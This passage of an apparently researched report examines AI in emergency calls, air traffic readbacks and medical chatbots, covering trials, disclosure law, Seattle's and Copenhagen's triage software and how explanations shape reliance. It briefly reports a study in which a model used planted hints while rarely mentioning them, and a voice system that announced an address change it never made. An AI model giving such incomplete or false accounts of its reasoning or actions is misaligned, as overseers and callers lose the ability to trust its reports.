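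Training a speech recogniser on its users' accents reduces errors. Wee and colleagues, whom Chung also cites, collected about 11 hours of air traffic speech with Southeast Asian accents and retrained a recogniser on it. This lowered the error rate on such speech to 9.82%, below that of models trained on Western accents.

Emergency calls are probably harder for speech recognisers than air traffic control in most respects. Pilots and controllers use a small set of standard phrases, so a recogniser can often identify a garbled word from the words around it. An emergency caller can say anything, in any accent, while crying, whispering or shouting over an alarm. Distress changes the pitch and pace of speech and breaks up sentences, and recognisers are trained mostly on calmer speech. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists distress, vague descriptions of symptoms and language differences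 among the difficulties that human dispatchers face on these calls as well. Error rates from air traffic control don't apply to emergency calls, so an emergency centre has to measure its own, separately for accented and distressed callers.

Street names are especially risky because a wrong one usually sounds as plausible as the right one. A system can read the address back and also ask for the nearest crossroads or landmark. If it has misheard the street, the crossroads or landmark is unlikely to match the address.

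### Software that checks readbacks

Controllers miss some wrong readbacks, so researchers have tried to build software that catches these errors. Chung cites a comparison by Pilmannová in which people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%. Chung also cites Helmke, who reports that software detected more than 80% of errors in a private set of recordings.

LLMs have improved the checking of readbacks, at least when they work from text. SCOPE, the system Deng and colleagues built, first uses a small classifier to label each exchange as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or as not a readback. The software then looks up similar exchanges, and an LLM uses them to compare the intention and key values of the two messages before it gives a final label. SCOPE sorted 91.05% of exchanges correctly and supplied a proper correction for 96.63% of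 the faulty readbacks. The corrections are simple to produce, because the software takes the controller's instruction and moves the call sign to the end. Trained controllers had transcribed the recordings, so the test left out speech recognition errors. The researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones.

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell how dangerous an error is. With help from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India, they defined levels of severity and constructed 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them faulty. Without examples or extra training, six models judged 71% to 79% of the readbacks correctly, which is poor, because calling every readback faulty would score 70%. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after training for the task. They still rated 6% to 8% of all the readbacks as less dangerous than they were,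 or roughly 9% to 12% of the faulty ones, since only faulty readbacks can be underrated.

Missing conditions were among the hardest errors to judge. "Climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" tells the pilot to pass a point called RIVER before climbing. Without the last two words, the pilot may climb at once, perhaps into another aircraft's path. An ordinary score barely falls when such a condition is lost. Chang and colleagues therefore used a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for the parts of an instruction together, so that one serious mistake pulls the total towards zero. When a model mistakes flight level 240 for 250, the weighted average is still 0.68 out of 1, while the geometric mean is 0.02. The geometric mean also agreed better with controllers' own ratings.

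False alarms are a further obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that one readback in 100 is wrong and that the software correctly classifies 95% of wrong readbacks and 95% of correct ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch 95 of the 100 errors and raise 495 false alarms. About five in six alarms would be false, and a busy controller might soon learn to ignore them.

### Patients and chatbots in the Oxford trial

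Unlike pilots and controllers, patients often don't know which facts matter, which makes it harder for a chatbot to help them even if its medical knowledge is good. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, revising each until they agreed on the best action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose an action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each talked to one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites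 such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLM given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participant using an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patient using an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |

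The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, largely because participants hadn't told them enough. Many participants who received a correct suggestion then failed to use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

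The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

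Medical exam questions don't capture these problems, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap". In several of the Oxford scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

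The trial ran from August to October 2024 and its models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems, which have more knowledge and may ask better questions. Participants also weren't ill, and they had the facts in writing. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but don't know whether their users will also do better. A model with more knowledge still depends on the patient to report where the pain is.

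*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in four countries of the Global South and found no improvement in safety as OpenAI upgraded its models. The share of users who received at least one high-risk response ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across the four countries. That share depends partly on how many questions each person asked, and a risky response doesn't always lead to harm. But the lack of improvement is evidence against assuming that upgrades have solved the problem.

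### One headache, two descriptions

In the Oxford trial, two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, consulted GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care.

Sudden onset is the classic sign of such a bleed, so the second description was more informative. But the first was alarming enough, because its three symptoms can also mean meningitis. The missing fact may not fully explain the different answers, because the same message might have got a different answer on another run.

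A confirming question could have changed the advice the first participant received if it had stated the assumption behind that advice, which was that the headache had built up gradually. The participant could then have corrected the model, because their scenario described a sudden headache during an evening at the cinema. Repeating the three symptoms wouldn't have helped, because the participant would have confirmed that all three were true and the model would still have been wrong about the onset.

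It is safer to offer a choice, such as whether the pain peaked within a minute or built up over hours, because frightened people may agree with any suggestion. But the question must not delay urgent advice. Because the participant had already mentioned a stiff neck, the model should have recommended emergency care first and asked about the onset afterwards. If the participant had mentioned only a bad headache, the answer could have determined whether to recommend rest or an ambulance.

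Some systems have a built-in confirmation step. Google's medical interviewer AMIE, for example, summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. *A Goal-Directed Dialogue System for Assistance in Safety-Critical Application* (2024) describes an assistant for pilots of ultralight aircraft who have to make an emergency landing. The assistant infers from observation what has gone wrong, such as an engine fire or a medical emergency, and asks the pilot to confirm, correct or add to this assessment before it plans the landing. A planning program chooses the questions. In tests, the assistant identified the situation much better than the generative chatbots of the time.

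### Asking before answering

Many models answer too early. GPT-4o, for example, recommended a dark room for a headache before asking when it began. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks with the instructions given either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models guessed at missing details, proposed a solution and then relied on it too heavily as more information arrived.

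In medical cases, waiting for all the information before diagnosing removes most of the accuracy loss that occurs when a case is spread over several messages. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) revealed each case piece by piece and varied when models were asked for the diagnosis. Accuracy was about 20% higher when they were asked only at the end than when they were asked at the start, and only about 4% lower than when they received the whole case in one message. The models could evidently combine information from separate messages if they waited for all of it.

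*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the tests, whose simulated users never correct a wrong assumption. Much of the lost performance returned when another program rewrote users' messages to make their intentions explicit. A real user might well object to a wrong assumption, but a caller who is in pain or trusts the system may be just as passive as the simulated users, so both explanations matter on a high-risk line.

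Newer models still do worse as a conversation continues, by amounts that vary with the test. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports losses in frontier models when users clarify, reject or revise a request. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, though the grading program lacked some of the earlier evidence, which may have distorted the result. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 to 59.0 by the second follow-up, but follow-up questions may simply be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting models look up documents improves their answers but doesn't remove the decline.

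Doctors are much better than models at questioning patients. In simulated consultations for *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models and needed fewer turns. The models often stopped early or missed the finding that would have distinguished one diagnosis from another. Their accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns, even though they kept asking relevant questions.

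An ordinary chatbot may answer a question without first asking the person for details. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version designed to ask for details. The standard model asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies. Participants found the other version more helpful and more relevant, but the study didn't measure whether its advice was more accurate.

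Where a chatbot places its questions also affects whether people answer them. In an earlier round of the Google study, only one participant in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions, because long replies buried them. In a round where the chatbot asked its questions before giving any answer, all ten participants responded. On the phone, where callers can't look back at what they missed, a system should probably ask one short question at a time.

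Clarifying questions can make people more likely to accept a faulty reply. Zheng and colleagues studied 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, and had half of them first answer two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's replies broke a requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged, against 39% in the other group, and spent less time reading. They also accepted more of the correct replies, 76% against 61%. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good replies from bad.

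Faults related to the questions went unnoticed more often than other faults (60% against 43%). A patient who has just answered a question about a headache may likewise assume that the advice properly accounts for the answer. The effect could be larger or smaller for health decisions, since people may check more carefully when they are worried.

### Making sure the advice arrives

A reply can be medically correct and still leave the patient unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example of a reply that contains relevant medical information but doesn't make it easy for a layperson to find what to do now. A patient who reads about painkillers, warning signs and emergency departments in one message may act on whichever part is most reassuring. The system should put the action first, in words such as "call an ambulance now", and explain later.

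Doctors and nurses check understanding with teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. It is similar to a pilot's readback but tests understanding as well as memory. A dialogue system could ask the caller what they will do next and compare the reply with its advice. If a caller with chest pain says they will see how they feel tomorrow, the system should repeat the advice and bring in a dispatcher. When somebody has stopped breathing, the dispatcher doesn't have time for teach-back and has to rely on short instructions and what the caller reports back.

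### Simulated callers and patients

Developers often test these steps with an LLM playing the caller, as τ-bench does with customers. Simulated callers are cheap and can supply thousands of rare emergencies, but the Oxford trial shows that they can be poor predictors of what people do. Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real participants varied much more. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real participants' success, and their choice of action was only weakly related. A developer who improved a system only on the scenarios where simulated patients did badly could have missed the ones that confused people.

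The simulated emergency calls in *DispatchMAS* have a similar weakness. LLMs played both caller and dispatcher in 100 calls, and physicians judged that the dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% of them. But an automated analysis rated 90.4% of the dialogue as emotionally neutral, unlike most real emergency calls. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed clinical flowcharts with 99.10% accuracy, again with simulated patients. This is good evidence that the software can follow a flowchart, but it doesn't show whether a worried person would give it the right answers.

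Tests that use written cases can also make a system look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of half of the emergencies, and argues that the test's format contributed to the failures.

*MTDiag* (2026) makes simulated patients more realistic by generating their messages with a model trained on real users' chats, so that the messages are vague and incomplete in the way people's often are. It leaves out patients who are unconscious or in agonising pain, which is reasonable for a chatbot that people type to, but an emergency line has to serve callers in agony and people calling for someone who is unconscious. Developers of an emergency line can use simulated calls to find faults early, but they also need trials with people under realistic pressure, and then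 supervised use on real calls, before they can know whether callers and the system understand each other.

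## Transparency: what has to be disclosed, explained and recorded

Transparency means making known that a machine is involved, what its output is based on, how certain that output is and what the machine did. Transparency fails when a caller understands every word a system says without realising that it is a system, or when a dispatcher reads an alert correctly without knowing what triggered it. The term covers at least five practices, which serve different people at different times.

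| Information | Who needs it | When | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine is talking | Callers and patients | Before they rely on its first answer | Mistaking a program for a professional, and so not asking for one |
| What an output rests on | The dispatcher, clinician or controller | With the output, in a form they can check at once | Acting on an alert that came from a misheard word |
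| How sure the system is | The professional, and anyone the system advises directly | With the output | Treating a guess as a finding |
| What the system and the people did | Investigators, injured people and developers | After an error, from records made at the time | A repeat of the error, or blame for the wrong person |
| An organisation uses the system | The public and its elected representatives | Before the system goes live | Years of use that nobody outside has examined |

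A phone line can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. For example, it may say in every greeting that it uses AI but keep no record of why it turned somebody away.

### The duty to say that a machine is talking

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires a system's provider to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Unlike the high-risk duties, this duty is already in force, even for systems that were on the market before August 2026. A large company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

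The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain in detail how to comply. On a phone call, a system should begin with an explicit spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". The word "assistant" alone is too vague, and a distinctive tone is not enough. Conversations about health or money, or with people in distress, will probably also need reminders. The system must disclose what it is whenever somebody asks.

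The duty to disclose has two exceptions, neither of which is for emergencies. One applies when it is obvious that the other party is a machine, but providers can't rely on it if children, elderly people or others who might not notice are likely to use the system. The other covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Police hotlines and banks' fraud lines therefore have to disclose that they use AI.

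Disclosures that appear only in the terms and conditions are not enough. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows why in its assessment of Woebot, a widely used mental health chatbot. Woebot scored well on transparency, and its website acknowledged that it was unsuitable for crises, but crucial information was often deep within its resources, where someone in a crisis is unlikely to look.

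Article 50(1) doesn't cover software that only advises a professional, such as a program that listens to emergency calls and prompts the dispatcher, even if the prompt affects whether an ambulance comes. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online edition of that part of the Act, narrows this gap. Organisations that use an Annex III high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. But this duty starts only in December 2027, and the article doesn't specify when or in what form organisations must inform them. Until then, the Act gives a caller no general right to learn that software is listening, although data protection law may require some notice.

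American rules vary by state. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. In phone calls, they must disclose the AI at the start and end and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, as well as appointment scheduling. It therefore doesn't require a booking bot to disclose anything, even though patients may tell it about symptoms such as chest pain.

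Utah's Senate Bill 226 of 2025 requires businesses that use AI to disclose it to consumers who clearly ask. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked if the interaction is high-risk, for example when AI gives personal medical advice. Disclosing AI only on request is a weak safeguard on a high-risk line, because the people most likely to be misled are those who never think to ask. Neither law appears to apply to a public 911 centre.

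### A caller with no time to listen

The Commission's example sentence takes about two seconds to say at ordinary speaking speed. If a patient in cardiac arrest loses ten percentage points of their chance of survival with every minute without chest compressions, which is near the top of the usual estimates, a two-second delay would lower that chance by a third of a percentage point, or about three lives in a thousand cardiac arrests. This harm is small but real. In return, callers who know they are talking to a machine can demand a person, and are less likely to assume that it has understood the screaming in the background.

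A system in New Orleans shows how this drawback could be reduced. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 service, has used AI since autumn 2023 to answer some calls about car crashes. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Callers who give any answer other than yes go back to the queue for a person.

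The New Orleans system doesn't tell callers they are speaking to AI, but its voice is obviously not human, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. In the EU, an obviously artificial voice would probably not be enough, because anyone, including a child, may call an emergency number. The system could instead say "New Orleans 911, AI speaking" before its question, which would add about a second to a greeting the caller has to hear anyway. European law seems to allow this, because the Commission lets providers choose the disclosure technique.

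Bad routing can waste far more time than a disclosure. In the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd. Government Technology reports that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the attack was recorded as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. This appears to conflict with OPCD's account that the AI answers only after somebody has reported a crash nearby. Publishing a log of the two calls could resolve the conflict.

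A spoken notice on every call achieves less when a dispatcher answers and software only listens. The caller is already talking to a person and can hardly hang up to avoid the software. People call 911 "because you have to", as the law professor Ryan Calo told the *Seattle Times*. To make a difference, disclosure of such a system has to reach the public before it goes live, while there is still time to object.

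### Seattle's unannounced AI

Seattle made no such disclosure in the more than two years its fire department used AI on medical 911 calls. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to every medical call and prompted dispatchers to transfer some of them to a nurse line in Texas, as Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line. If a nurse orders an ambulance, it is exempt from the usual time limits, and the city doesn't track how long the patient waits.

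In 2022, a retired woman named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after her call was transferred to the nurse line. She never got care and was later found dead. This happened before the prompts began, so it isn't evidence against the AI, but it shows the harm a wrong transfer can cause.

The department replied that "the dispatcher still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody penalises a dispatcher for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise said that its software supports dispatchers' work and doesn't override their judgement. These replies show who makes the decision but not how much the prompts influence it. Corti had published a statement in which the department's medical director credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. When Beekman asked, the department corrected the figure to 32%. Even a 32% increase suggests that the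 prompts change what dispatchers do, unless something else changed at the same time.

It is unknown whether the change is for the better, because the department had no figures on how patients fared. Corti says the extra transfers followed the department's protocols, and they may have freed ambulances for sicker people. The medical director had hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. The city never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. In a public review, the city could have asked for evidence on these effects before dispatchers saw the first prompt.

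The press coverage led to some changes. The fire chief answered questions before a city council committee, and officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program, according to Beekman's later report, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The Seattle Fire Department also promised to be open about its future use of AI. It published the *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for its next Corti product, an app that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Under the assessment, crews must tell patients about the app before starting it if the patient's condition allows, and patients can refuse.

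The suggested wording is much better than silence, but it has faults. It mentions "a transcription technology" but not AI, although an LLM picks out the medical information from the transcript. It also includes a promise that nobody will store the patient's information outside the official medical record, although, according to the assessment, the data are stored in Corti's cloud until processing is complete.

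Once the EU's duties for high-risk systems apply, public authorities will not be allowed to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Software like Seattle's would probably qualify as high-risk, since it sorts emergency calls by how quickly the patient needs help. A database entry would at least let a journalist or councillor find out that the software exists and ask about it, though it wouldn't show whether the software works.

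### Copenhagen's alerts without reasons

Copenhagen's emergency service adopted an earlier system to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. The software turned the call into text and passed the result to a classifier, which decided whether to alert the dispatcher. It gave no reasons, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) examined the system with a method called Z-Inspection. The team included philosophers, social scientists, lawyers, doctors and engineers, who held workshops with the people responsible for the system. They described each problem in their own words and then matched it to the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. For example, it was unclear whether the software was meant to advise dispatchers or control them, and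 the team classified this under respect for human autonomy.

The paper calls the team independent, but its leader, Zicari, describes the work in his slides as a self-assessment done jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, the lead author of the earlier studies of the system, also co-wrote the paper. This gave the team inside knowledge but made the assessment less independent than an outside audit.

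The team objected to the unexplained alerts mainly because dispatchers had no way to judge whether to follow them. Dispatchers were legally liable for mistakes, yet nobody had settled whether they should defer to the software or had to justify rejecting an alert. They had also played no part in designing the software. Callers didn't know that AI was involved.

The team also identified several tensions. The software had done better than dispatchers on old recordings but brought no significant improvement in a randomised trial. Catching more cardiac arrests meant more false alarms, which occupy ambulances and can lead to chest compressions on people who don't need them. The team found no justification for the balance the developers had chosen between the two. The software also missed more cardiac arrests when the caller spoke with a heavy dialect, didn't speak Danish or wasn't in the same room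 as the patient.

The team treated this last problem as a "true dilemma" between fairness and accuracy, which seems too strong. Developers can often reduce such errors by training on more calls from the people the software serves badly, as researchers did with Southeast Asian accents in air traffic control. This takes money and time, but it need not make the software less accurate for anyone else.

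Zicari's first recommendation is to show dispatchers what contributed to an alert, such as particular words, the tone of voice or breathing sounds. An accurate explanation can include only what the model used, so if the classifier received only text, tone and breathing can't be among the reasons. In the same recommendation, Zicari also attributes the trial's result to dispatchers' lack of trust, though the slides elsewhere list this as one of several hypotheses. The assessment didn't test whether showing dispatchers the reasons for an alert would have led to better decisions.

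### Whether explanations improve decisions

Several experiments have found that explanations make people agree with a system more often, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews or answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations led people to accept more of its recommendations, including the wrong ones, but did not improve their results further.

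In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

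The explanations in that study were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. They should have exposed the biased models by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. But a heat map shows only which areas the model used, and a clinician can usually think of a reason why a highlighted area might matter.

Explanations have helped when people could check them faster than they could do the task themselves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, people who saw the AI's route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the exit it chose, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference.

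*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied more on an LLM's answers, whether correct or incorrect, when it gave supporting details. They relied less on incorrect answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Developers can design systems to provide sources but can't plan for contradictions, although software that removes contradictions from an answer would also remove a useful warning.

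In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), people checked factual claims faster with an LLM's explanations than with a search engine, but they trusted the LLM too much when the explanations were wrong. Asking the LLM to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though people still did no better than with a search engine.

For a dispatcher, the most useful explanation for an alert is therefore probably a short quotation from the call. If an alert shows the words "he's making a snoring noise", the dispatcher can remember whether the caller said that and ask whether the patient is breathing normally. A list of statistical weights would take longer to interpret than the call allows. None of these experiments involved a live emergency, where dispatchers have to read while listening, so an emergency centre should test its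 explanations on dispatchers during simulated calls.

LLMs can also write out their reasoning, but this may not show what led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

### Saying how sure the system is

People can take in a statement of uncertainty more quickly than an explanation. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with an LLM's help. When the LLM began its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance.

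Expressions of doubt help only if the system uses them more often when it is wrong. If it adds one to every answer, callers will learn to ignore them, or a patient who needs an ambulance may take the doubt as permission to wait. The system should therefore state its uncertainty about the cause separately from its advice on what to do, for example, "I can't tell what is causing this, but call an ambulance now".

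Professionals can use numbers if someone has checked them against results. Fewer than one in five of the Copenhagen system's alerts in the trial were correct, according to Zicari. A dispatcher who knows this can treat an alert as a reason to ask another question rather than as a diagnosis. The knowledge also makes false alarms less surprising, although a dispatcher who hears four or more of them for every real cardiac arrest may still stop paying attention.

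### Records that allow an error to be reconstructed

After a death, an investigator needs to know whether the software misheard the caller, the model drew the wrong conclusion or the dispatcher rejected a correct alert. The investigator can't determine all of this from a transcript. In Ray and colleagues' voice tests, for example, one system announced an address change but never made it, which the transcript alone would not have shown.

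A usable record includes the original audio, the text the software derived from it and every command the system sent. It also includes the version of the model and its instructions, since both may have changed by the time anyone investigates. For software that advises a professional, the record should show when each alert appeared and what the professional did next. It should also cover calls without an alert, because otherwise nobody can count the emergencies the software missed.

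People harmed by the system also have a claim to these records. Calo argued in Beekman's report that a person whom the system wrongly routes out of 911 "has a right to know how it happened". Respecting that right in Seattle would require recording whether a prompt preceded the transfer.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. That minimum is short for settings where a death may lead to a lawsuit. Pamela Hogan's estate settled its lawsuit with the ambulance contractor in summer 2026, about four years after her call. If an AI prompt had played a part in her transfer and the city had kept the logs only for the legal minimum, they would have been deleted years before the settlement.

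Storing records for longer increases the risk to privacy, because emergency calls contain very sensitive information. Seattle's app for paramedics deletes its data after processing. This protects patients from leaks, but if a patient later disputes a dose or a symptom, nobody can compare the app's transcript with the recording. An emergency service could keep the full record of every call for a few months, then delete the routine ones. It could keep records of calls that ended in a death, a serious injury or a complaint until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

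## Trust and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and it depends only partly on how much people trust the system. An emergency centre can use a log of each alert and the dispatcher's response to count how often dispatchers relied on the software appropriately, including in cases where nobody died.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

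In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as sending an ambulance because the software raised an alert. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, available time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect it. A dispatcher may be too busy to read an alert they would have trusted or, fearing blame, may follow one they distrust.

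Trustworthiness is a property of the system and of the organisation behind it. A working group on conversational agents at a Dagstuhl computer science seminar listed competence, reliability, consistency and honesty among its components (Porcheron, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Definition, conceptualisation and measurement of trust*). Users can rarely check these qualities, so they judge the system by what they can see or hear. A humanlike manner may make people trust a system more without making it more trustworthy.

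The Dagstuhl group also separates the trust people need to start a conversation, to share information, to act on a recommendation and to come back. A patient may describe symptoms to a chatbot and then ignore its advice. Asking callers whether they trusted the system therefore doesn't measure whether they relied on it.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust can also be too coarse if it stays the same while the system's ability varies. For example, a dispatcher who trusted Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software equally on every call would trust it too much when the caller spoke in a heavy dialect and too little on clearer calls.

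Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance: after a true alert, the dispatcher starts CPR instructions | Over-reliance: the dispatcher sends a cardiac arrest team to somebody who has fainted |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance: the dispatcher dismisses a true alert | Appropriate reliance: the dispatcher checks the patient's breathing and dismisses a false alert |

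Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills lost much of the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

The absence of an alert also counts as advice, because a dispatcher may take it to mean that there is no cardiac arrest. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human factors researchers call it an error of omission when people miss a problem because the system did not alert them, and an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. Automation bias can cause both, but not every such error is a sign of bias, since a dispatcher who follows a false alert is only unlucky if nothing on the call contradicted it.

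### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's software for recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls is the best-documented case of good advice that changed very little. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first tested it on old recordings. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table*, a review by the international resuscitation committee ILCOR, gives the results. Among 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1% of these and the dispatchers 72.5%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, ten seconds less than the dispatchers'.

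The software had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers, meaning that it recognised a larger share of real cardiac arrests. It also raised more false alarms, because its specificity, the share of other calls correctly identified as not being cardiac arrests, was 97.3%, compared with 98.8% for the dispatchers.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then ran a randomised trial on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert or the software only logged it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who heeded it had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor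 at once.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls and analysed the 654 that turned out to be cardiac arrests and met their other criteria. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = .15). Recognition took an average of 1.72 minutes with alerts and 1.70 without. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

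Across all the calls it processed, the software again had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%) and lower specificity (97.4% against 99.6%). Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so they seem to have reached their conclusion from the call itself, at almost the same speed as without an alert.

### Why most of the alerts were false

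Cardiac arrests are rare, so even a specificity of 97.4% can produce many false alarms. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.66%) involved one. Applying its sensitivity and specificity to these calls gives approximately the following numbers:

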